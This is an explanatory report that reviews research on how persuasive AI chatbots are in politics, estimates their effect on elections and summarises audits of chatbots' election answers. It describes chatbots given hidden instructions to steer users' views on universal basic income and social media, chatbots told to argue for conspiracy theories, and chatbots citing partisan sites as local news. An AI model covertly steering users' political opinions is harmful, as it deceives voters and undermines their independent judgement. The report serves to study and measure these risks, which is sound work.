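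Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones. This held across countries and models, even though all the chatbots had instructions to stay truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models have more information about some positions than others. If two rival campaigns used the same model with the same instructions, one side's voters would still hear more inaccurate claims.

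### Chatbots compared with advertisements

In the American election, chatbots moved ratings by two to three points on a scale of 0 to 100. This is about twice the effect of the average campaign advertisement that Coppock and colleagues tested, which moved ratings by 0.049 on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 1.2 points out of 100. The chatbot conversations also lasted several minutes and needed the voter's active participation. For this election, Vargiu and Nai therefore go too far in concluding that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale" from campaign advertising.

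A direct comparison within one study is better, because participants and questions differ between studies. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, assigned participants to talk with a chatbot, watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, or watch a non-political video. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points and the campaign video by 13.5.

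A second comparison, on the minimum wage, failed because the survey showed a blank page instead of the video, so Chen and colleagues used the effect of a similar advertisement from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples. By this estimate, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 percentage points and the advertisement by 5.9. Across the two comparisons, the chatbots were 1.5 to 2.3 times as persuasive as the advertisements. The chatbots also had more time than the advertisements, and typically wrote about 600 words, roughly four times what a person says in a minute.

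These effects look much larger than the 9.4 points in the British experiments, but the measures differ. Chen and colleagues counted the share of people who expressed any support, so someone who went from neutral to mild agreement counted as a full change.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive of the four models on both issues. xAI's Grok 4 was the least persuasive on immigration and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the least persuasive on the minimum wage, although the gaps between neighbouring models were often small. In November 2025 the researchers ran a second experiment with 6,157 people and mostly newer models, in which each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Across the two experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok models the least. In the first experiment, though, the best and worst models on an issue were only about four percentage points apart,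 while the average effect differed by nearly seven points between the issues. An assessor could therefore learn more by testing one model on several issues than by testing several models on one.

Chen and colleagues also reused the instruction to rely on facts that had worked in the British experiments, but it made no difference overall. GPT-4.1's persuasive effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, and the small gains for the other models in the first experiment could easily be due to chance. The 27% gain from that instruction therefore does not hold for every model, perhaps because some already use plenty of facts without being told to.

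### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually want people to do something, such as vote, donate or sign a petition. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Chatbots tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, gave their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic.

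The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment also gave the organisation £0.08 more of a bonus payment. When they could redirect a donation to a different charity, the share who kept it with the organisation was 11.3 percentage points higher.

The researchers found no sign that the chatbots that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, neither figure rules out a moderate correlation. The strategies in the second experiment also differed little in how many signatures they produced,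 which makes any correlation hard to detect.

The instruction to use facts about the issue provides better evidence. In the second experiment, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, increasing the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points. Letting the chatbot choose freely among all the techniques was most effective, with an increase of 23.7 points. Across conditions, people's reports of how much they had learned closely tracked changes in opinion, but not signing.

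Opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Lin and colleagues saw something similar in the United States, where chatbots changed the preferences of opponents and made supporters more likely to say they would vote. A study that only measures opinions can therefore miss a chatbot's effect on people who already agree with the position it argues for. But signing a petition takes little effort, and these results may not apply to harder actions such as changing a diet or getting vaccinated.

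### Correcting false beliefs

The same experimental method shows that chatbots can talk people out of false beliefs. The 16.5-point fall in conspiracy belief that Bengio and colleagues cite comes from Costello and colleagues (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo talked with people about a conspiracy theory they believed and gave evidence tailored to it. Belief fell by about 20% from its starting level, and it also fell among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

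Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the conversations did not change belief in conspiracies that really happened, so the chatbot was not simply making people dismiss every claim of a plot. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as accurate and none as false, a much better record than that of the political chatbots. There are plenty of true facts against most conspiracy theories, which may be why the chatbot did not need to invent any.

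Researchers have repeated the experiment on harder subjects. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Conversations that checked each person's own claim reduced confidence in it more than a plain statement that it was wrong. Tailoring arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring information. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, found that the conversations substantially reduced belief among 1,224 believers. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can also counter emerging conspiracy theories before people become attached to them.

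Experiments like these can easily exaggerate the effect. Researchers recruit people who rate their belief highly, and some of them will have given a higher rating than usual that day. Their next rating will tend to be lower even if nothing happens in between. *Just the Facts* (2026) allows for this in an experiment with 903 people, where the control group talks to the chatbot about an unrelated topic. In another experiment, with 1,290 other people, researchers removed features of the original conversation one at a time to see which mattered. An earlier version of the paper, *Just the facts*, reported that the effect survived most such changes.

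Chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories, as they did in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) when told to argue for them. Telling the chatbots to use only accurate information greatly reduced this effect. In the political experiments, falsehoods appeared to add little to persuasion, so a developer could probably require accuracy without making a chatbot much worse at debunking.

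It is easy to say whether a chatbot's influence was good when a belief is plainly false, but much harder for policy questions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, people hear balanced information and discuss it with one another before giving their opinion again. Moving people in the same direction as deliberation does would count in a chatbot's favour. The study tried this with 4,088 Americans and 65 policy proposals. The standard depends on the quality of the poll, but it avoids treating every change of opinion as harm.

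### Learning about politics from a chatbot

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics want information, and nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of use for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. They surveyed 2,499 people just after the British general election of July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked about politics or current affairs before the election, which amounts to 13% of eligible voters. When the researchers asked in the same survey where people had got political information, only 9% chose chatbots, so the measured rate of use depends on how the question is worded.

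In the main experiment, 1,147 people each researched two of four political topics, which included immigration and climate change. They were randomly assigned to use a chatbot or a search engine. In both groups, research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones. Chatbot users were 6% to 10% faster, taking about 18 minutes for both tasks, compared with about 20 for search engine users.

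The paper's title claims that chatbots were as effective as search, which is stronger than the result supports. The estimated difference was only 0.02, compared with an overall effect of research of 0.26, but the data are compatible with differences from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat only differences within 0.05 of zero as negligible, so the whole range would have to fall within that limit to show that the two methods were equivalent. The chatbots may have taught people anywhere from a third less than search to half more. Even so, the experiment found no sign that these chatbots left people more misinformed than search did.

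In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people believed. Other studies have found that persuasive chatbots have large effects, but in this one people had a research task of their own, and the main measure was belief in specific facts. People who are looking something up may be harder to persuade than people who have agreed to debate an issue.

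### What payment leaves unknown

Researchers paid participants in most of these experiments, which is the main limit on applying the results to ordinary life. The British participants could collect their fee after two turns, yet they carried on for seven on average. This suggests that people who have started talking to a political chatbot don't mind continuing. It doesn't show that they would start without payment, or choose the chatbot over everything else on their phones. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to get people to have.

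According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This may have put some of them on their guard, since short warnings cut the persuasive effect by 48% in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). Chatbots that steer people without disclosing it could therefore have larger effects than these experiments measured.

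Payment also changes who takes part. An experiment can pay a Trump supporter to spend ten minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot, but few Trump supporters would seek one out. If a campaign's chatbot mostly attracts existing supporters, it will change few minds, and results on petitions and turnout will be a better guide to its influence than results on opinion.

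## Estimating the effect on a whole population

According to the political scientist John Zaller, a person has to receive a message and then accept it to be persuaded. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply this account to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They point out that almost all research on AI persuasion looks only at acceptance. Researchers who pay someone to discuss immigration with a chatbot ensure that the person receives the message. Outside the study, the same person might have asked the chatbot for something else, such as help with a spreadsheet, and never received the message.

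An estimate of the effect on a whole population has to include how many people a message reaches and how much it influences them. A field experiment from November 2026 measured both in the same people.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it through tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Those who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences. Average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over this period.

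The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group (1,422 people), the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The argument had to be one or two sentences long, appear at most once per conversation, and come up only when the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. The control group (1,106 people) used an unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 people also used an unmodified chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

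Velez and colleagues chose basic income, a subject that should make persuasion easier. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and a chatbot can raise it naturally when people ask everyday questions about money and work.

Even so, eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved it by 0.36. To express this in votes, the researchers treated one survey question, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure. Stealth persuasion moved 1% of people to the side the chatbot argued for, and the overt conversation moved 21%.

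| | Stealth, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Shift in the imagined vote, percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth effect on opinion only just passes the researchers' preregistered one-sided test, and the effect on the imagined vote is not distinguishable from zero. Two months of hidden steering shifted opinion by about 0.05 points on the original five-point scale, almost exactly the average effect that Coppock and colleagues found for watching one campaign advertisement in a survey.

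The experiment could detect such a small effect only because the researchers had asked participants about basic income up to six times before the treatment began. Using those earlier answers reduced the standard error to 0.018. It would otherwise have been roughly 0.04 for two groups of this size, which is larger than the effect.

### Rarely received and weakly accepted

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations with the stealth group. Over the eight weeks, 60% of the group encountered at least one mention. After five weeks only a third had, so the researchers added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

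If rarity were the whole explanation, the people who heard the arguments should have moved about as much as those in the overt conversation. Velez and colleagues checked this by dividing the overall effect by the share of people the treatment reached. Being in the stealth group raised by 51 percentage points the chance of having at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. (This is lower than 60% because some mentions did not argue that side.) The result is an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for those reached, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. A company that reached every user in this way would therefore only double its effect, to about a fifth of what one open argument achieved.

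Repetition did not seem to increase persuasion either. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings that person would give the chatbot. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. One likely reason is that each stealth conversation contained so little about basic income. The sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one.

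An earlier test on the same service suggests that secrecy does not explain the small effect on basic income. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Some got a version with a hidden instruction to stress social media's benefits for mental health, and the others got a balanced version. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect on basic income. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and no longer detectable after nine weeks. A hidden slant can evidently change opinions when people are already discussing the subject, but it does much less as an aside in a conversation about a household budget.

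Some participants noticed the asides. At the end of the experiment, the stealth group rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did (by 0.12 standard deviations) and as more likely to be trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that steered its users would therefore lose some of them. That may be right, but these differences are about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, and the stealth group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. However, participants were paid for ten conversations a week, which may have kept them from leaving.

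The participants were also unusual. The researchers emailed 4.97 million voters, and fewer than one in a thousand (4,423) enrolled. Participants were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general, and they knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Velez and colleagues paid people to use a chatbot, but the best evidence on ordinary use comes from company logs. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only 0.51% were about elections or voting. About 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, were requests for advice on whom or what to vote for.

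*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of usage data that Anthropic publishes, also finds that about half a percent of American conversations with Claude are about politics, which ranks next to home furnishing among topics. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

The shares of Claude conversations about politics and elections rise as a vote approaches. In states that held primaries in May 2026, the political share rose by about 20%. The increase in November was far larger. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on the day of the midterms, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share for elections. An assessor who relied on data from a quiet week would badly underestimate how many people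 ask a chatbot about an election near a vote.

The share of conversations about a topic also doesn't determine the share of people who discuss it. Suppose every chatbot user has 40 conversations a month, and 0.51% of all conversations are about elections. That is about one election conversation for every five users. If these conversations were spread at random among users, about 18% of users would have at least one during the month. If they all came from a few enthusiasts who had ten each, only about 2% of users would.

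In the field experiment, the stealth group had about 65 conversations per person, and basic income came up in 3.4% of those conversations. If the mentions had been spread at random, they would have reached about 90% of the group. They reached 60%, because some people gave the chatbot many chances to raise the subject and others gave it hardly any.

Surveys count people directly. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, and 13% said they used chatbots to get news. The same share of eligible British voters had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs before the 2024 election. Both figures are about 25 times the share of conversations about elections, but they don't contradict it, because they count people rather than conversations. News is also a wider subject than voting.

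### From one user to an electorate

The effect on an electorate can now be estimated with a simple product:

population shift = share of voters who use the chatbot × share of those users reached × effect on those reached

Suppose a company wants a ballot measure on basic income to pass, and a quarter of voters use its chatbot. That share is a generous assumption. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults told Pew they had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. But several companies share these users, and some people have tried a chatbot only once. Most non-users are 50 or older, according to *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (Tech Newsday, 2026), and older people vote more, so the share of users is probably lower among voters than among all adults.

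Participants in the experiment received arguments against whatever view they already held. A company that backs one side can only win over users who don't yet support that side, so the calculation must also include the share of users in that group, which we assume is half.

It is easy to count exposure twice in the next step. The one-point shift in the imagined vote is an average over the whole stealth group, including people who never saw an argument, so multiplying it by the share reached would discount it for them a second time. The one-point figure can be used as it is. Alternatively, dividing it by the share reached, 51%, gives about two points for those reached, and multiplying that by 51% gives one point again.

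In the overt case, the chatbot argues openly with every user who raises the measure. We assume that 10% of users raise it in the month before the vote, which is between the 2% and 18% worked out above.

| | Stealth case | Overt case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voters who use the chatbot | 25% | 25% |
| Share of those users not yet in favour | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those reached | 51% | 10% |
| Effect on those reached, percentage points | 2.0 (−3.1 to 7.3) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
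| Shift in the whole vote, percentage points | 0.13 (−0.2 to 0.5) | 0.26 (0.2 to 0.3) |
| Change in the winning margin, percentage points | 0.25 (−0.4 to 0.9) | 0.5 (0.4 to 0.6) |

The margin changes by twice the shift, because a voter who switches takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other.

The central estimate for stealth persuasion is about the size of Joe Biden's 2020 margin in Georgia (about 0.24 percentage points) and about a sixth of Donald Trump's 2024 margin in the national popular vote (about 1.5 points). Its interval ranges from a small effect in the opposite direction to one large enough to overturn most American state results that people remember as close. Anyone who applied the 21 points from the survey experiment to the whole electorate would have predicted a landslide.

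The interval for the overt case is narrow because it includes only the experiment's sampling error. Most of the uncertainty comes from the guess of 10%. The margin changes by 0.1 points if the true figure is 2%, and by 0.9 points if it is 18%. The 21 points were also measured within minutes of the conversation. In the experiments that followed people up, a little over a third of the effect remained after a month, so a conversation at the start of October would have much less effect in November. After allowing for these factors, the estimated effects in the overt and stealth cases are about the same size, although one open conversation has ten to twenty times the effect of eight weeks of asides.

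### The price of reaching a voter

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to buy people's attention, and Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost. They first compared chatbots with campaign videos in two survey experiments with 10,417 people in total, and found no consistent difference. On tuition fees for illegal immigrants, both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about five points of that increase remained after five weeks.

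The researchers then paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. The advertisements cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If each conversation has a lasting effect of five percentage points, 20 conversations win one vote, for about $74. Offering people a dollar to take part lowered the cost per vote to $53. When participants were recruited through Prolific, it was $48.

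The estimate for conventional advertising assumed that unskippable YouTube videos cost $50 per thousand viewings. Twelve academics and campaign practitioners also estimated how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in real life. Their median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Using the lowest answer, the videos cost $100 per vote, so chatbots looked cheaper.

That ranking depends almost entirely on the assumption that 1% of the advertisements' effect survives. With the other figures unchanged, the advertisements' cost per vote in dollars is one divided by the share that survives. At 14%, a vote costs about $7, far less than with any of the chatbots, and advertisements become cheaper than chatbots once about 2% survives. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the chatbots would keep the full effect measured in the survey, although they noticed that people recruited through Meta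 engaged less than those on Prolific. Two other findings favor the chatbots. Kalla and Broockman's field experiments put the effect of campaign contact in general elections at zero, which makes 14% look optimistic. Three of the researchers from the original comparison also repeated it with newer models, which did better than advertisements.

The evidence for limits on scale is stronger. When the Meta advertisement offered a dollar, 8,253 people saw it and 73 (0.9%) exchanged at least two messages with the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would yield about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that got all of them to talk to the chatbot would gain 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people, but even if 1% of them talked to the chatbot, the campaign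 would gain only 21,000 votes.

### What would make the effect larger or smaller

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argued in September that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, while getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The field experiment appeared two months later and supports his claim about attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and concludes that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. That conclusion is too strong, because a shift of 0.13 points would be invisible in an election result. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, says more cautiously that AI "probably" does not out-persuade professionals outside the laboratory.

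Better models could raise acceptance. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 18,978 conversations, AI systems reliably out-persuaded professional canvassers and world championship debaters. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations to Save the Children. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, because coached human experts could match an AI held to human speed and message length. But this advantage needs a long exchange, and the stealth chatbot had only two sentences.

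Velez and colleagues steered their chatbot only through its instructions, but a company could also train a model to be persuasive. In the British experiments, such training raised one small model's effect by about half but added little to commercial models. An increase of that size would raise the stealth estimate from 0.13 to about 0.2 points. Longer use might also increase the effect, since four weeks is a short time to build trust in a chatbot. The weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect growing over the eight weeks, although nearly half of the people who encountered a mention did so only in the last three weeks.

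The breadth of a chatbot's influence could matter more than its strength. A company that steered people to the left or right on many issues at once might have far more opportunities to do so than the issue of basic income provided, but outside auditors would also have more chances to notice. If campaigns planted slanted material on the websites that chatbots search, every company's chatbot could pass on the same slant without any company intending it. If this exposed 49% of voters instead of 25%, the stealth estimate would roughly double.

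People also read AI-written text without opening a chatbot. In the survey reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 62% said they would rely on Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google puts AI summaries above many of its results. Nobody yet knows how many political searches produce a summary. People who search have chosen to look up the subject, and the participants in the social media test were in effect paid to do the same. The experiment on basic income may therefore be a poor guide to how a slanted summary would affect people who search.

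The estimate should be smaller for other reasons too. People hold much firmer views on presidential candidates than on basic income. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, an overtly persuasive conversation moved stated votes by only about two percentage points. If a quarter of voters used the chatbot and a tenth of them had that conversation, the overall vote would move by 0.05 percentage points. This figure does not need to be halved, because the experiment included people who already supported the candidate. Voters who raise politics with a chatbot also tend to be the most engaged, and Velez and colleagues point out that such people are usually the hardest to persuade.

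A slant that nobody told the model to adopt probably has an even weaker effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model was much more persuasive when told to argue for one side than when left to discuss the topic naturally.

Rival chatbots can also cancel each other out. If a chatbot with 25% of voters leaned one way and an equally persuasive one with 15% leaned the other, the net effect would equal that of a single chatbot with 10%, or 0.05 points in the stealth case. They don't cancel out if all the popular chatbots lean the same way. A company that wanted a bigger effect could have its chatbot raise the subject more often, but users would notice, as they did in May 2025 when xAI's chatbot Grok brought up South African politics in conversations about baseball.

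The calculation is least reassuring for small contests. Anthropic found that requests for help choosing how to vote were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures than for prominent elections. These voters raise the subject themselves, often have no party label to go by, and may consult no other source. If a tenth of the voters in a judicial race asked the same chatbot for advice, and a slant in its answers changed the choice of one in five of them, two percent of the vote would switch sides, changing the margin by four percentage points.

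## Checking the information that AI puts before the public

If a tenth of the voters in a judicial race ask the same chatbot for advice, it matters a lot whether its answers are accurate and fair. Researchers can check this with an audit, which involves asking several chatbots a fixed set of questions and grading the answers. Several organisations ran audits before the US midterm elections of November 2026, and the share of election answers they graded as failures ranged from none to 90%. Most of this variation comes from differences in what they asked and what they counted as a failure.

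### How to run an audit

An audit should start from questions that people really ask. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, took the 30 main questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) from their audiences' searches. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, asked current and former election officials what voters want to know.

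Graders need to know the right answer before they read the chatbot's answer. For each question, de la Fuente and colleagues first wrote out everything a voter would need to know, including deadlines and exceptions, and checked it against official sources. This let them distinguish wrong answers from accurate but incomplete ones that could still lead to a rejected ballot.

Sources need a separate check, because a correct answer can cite a page that doesn't support it. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries were not supported by the cited sources, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

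Chatbots generate text partly at random, so auditors should ask each question more than once. If a chatbot gets a question wrong 10% of the time, asking once will miss the problem nine times out of ten. Asking ten times gives a 65% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer, and it takes about 30 attempts to raise that above 95%. But repeating questions can't make up for having too few of them. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* is based on 416 answers from four chatbots to only 13 questions about Russian disinformation.

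Repeating an audit over months shows whether the chatbots themselves are changing. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put 573 questions, with 22 variations on each, to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Events in the presidential campaign should not have affected the answers to some questions, so a shift in those answers probably meant that the model had changed. The study found both gradual and sudden changes, some of which matched no announced update.

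Some of the variations added a phrase such as "I am a Democrat". This changed every model's answers to some degree, and in the initial analysis Gemini models were the most sensitive and GPT models the least. Auditors should compare these changes with how much the answers vary when an identical question is repeated, or they will mistake random variation for political tailoring. They also have to decide which differences matter. Democrats and Republicans may need different explanations of how to vote in a primary, but they should get the same account of who won the 2020 election.

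### News answers graded by journalists

For the EBU and BBC study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, without knowing which assistant had written them. They found at least one significant problem, not necessarily a factual error, in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, such as a missing source or one that did not back up the claim, which affected 31% of answers. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20%.

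Gemini raised the average considerably. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three, whose average was 34%. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio programme as fact, attributed it to Radio France, and linked to a video from a British newspaper.

Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material, with wording such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Few people would type this, and it may have produced extra sourcing errors. The broadcasters also compete with the assistants for audiences, and the EBU used the results to call for action from regulators. Hiding the assistants' names stopped graders from favouring one of them, but graders could still have been strict with all four. Nobody graded ordinary web search results for comparison.

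The BBC had run a similar audit a few months earlier, and the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's results fell from 51% to 37% between the two audits. Some of that improvement may come from easier questions, because the second audit's questions had to be set further in advance and so probably covered fewer fast-moving stories. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those results cover models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations old.

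### Voting information before the midterms

Chatbots gave poor voting information at the start of the 2024 campaign. That February, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reported experts' tests of five models. Google's Gemini got nearly two-thirds of its answers wrong, according to PBS, and Meta's Llama 2 invented a service for voting by text message in California.

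Four groups tested newer models before the 2026 midterms. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries. In June, De la Fuente and colleagues tested six models on voting rules in ten states. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, according to its vice president, Lawrence Norden, in Hendrix's interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026). Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on elections and other news topics, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

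| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of election answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| States United, second round | A factual error | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English questions | Inaccurate or outdated information | 12% |
| The same | Inaccurate, outdated, incomplete or unclear information | 29% |
| Brennan Center, described to Hendrix | A factual error | About 33% |
| The same | A factual error or a bad citation | 50% |
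| Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg Government | A factual error | Nearly 36% |
| The same | A failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The results at the top and bottom of the table are less dramatic than they look. In its first round, in autumn 2025, States United found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In its second round, a few months later, it found none in 402 answers. But Google had started replacing its written summaries with lists of links in early February, and all 79 answers from one of the three test conditions were such lists, which contain no claims that could be wrong. The second round also covered three states instead of six. The 90% figure counts an answer as a failure if it falls short on any one of three criteria, including bias, and people disagree widely about what counts as biased.

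Many answers were accurate but incomplete. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, and mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of all its answers.

The models differed widely in the June audit. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered 150 of the English questions once, so chance could easily explain the order of those four, but not the gap between them and GPT-5.5. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

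Every model did worse in Spanish than in English. The average share of accurate and complete answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish, and DeepSeek's share dropped from 64% to 40%. People could miss this gap in a national average, because most of the users it covers ask in English.

Chatbots were much better at rejecting false claims about fraud. In the June audit, no model endorsed misleading claims more than 4% of the time, and in the Brennan Center's test every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, even under repeated questioning. Models can draw on many existing rebuttals of familiar stories about rigged machines. Local questions are harder. Anchor Change reports that the think tank Demos found misinformation in the answers to 34% of its questions about three Scottish constituencies, including invented scandals and a false claim that voters needed identification.

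All of these results date quickly, and an audit may not test the product that voters use. De la Fuente and colleagues queried five of their six models through developers' interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in consumer apps. They also chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, where errors are most likely. By 20 October, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to voting information compiled with state and local election officials (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*), so the June results may understate how well ChatGPT did in November. But on the eve of the vote, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

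### Partisan sites cited as local news

Some American political groups run websites that look like independent local newspapers, which critics call "pink slime". NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked seven chatbots 24 questions each about the midterms. The chatbots cited such sites in 48.2% of their answers, according to an article by two NewsGuard analysts quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). ChatGPT did so most often (70.8%) and Grok least (29.2%). Only one of the 81 answers that cited such a site identified it as partisan.

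The 48.2% figure applies to questions that NewsGuard built from stories 12 of these sites had already covered, so it isn't the chance that a voter's question will lead to a partisan site. If one in 50 of voters' political questions concerned such a story, and the chatbots cited the sites at the same rate for those questions and never for others, about 1% of answers would cite one. Nobody has published the true proportion. It is probably higher for local races, where a pink slime site may be one of the few outlets covering a candidate.

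The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, although NewsGuard had chosen six of each. The analysts suspect this is because the left-leaning sites publish far more. If so, even a chatbot that did not select sources by political leaning would give one side's material more exposure.

### Political slant and the meaning of neutrality

Many early studies of slant gave chatbots a political questionnaire and plotted the answers on a left-right scale. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that this method is unreliable. Models gave substantially different answers when they could respond freely instead of choosing an option, and small changes in wording also affected their answers.

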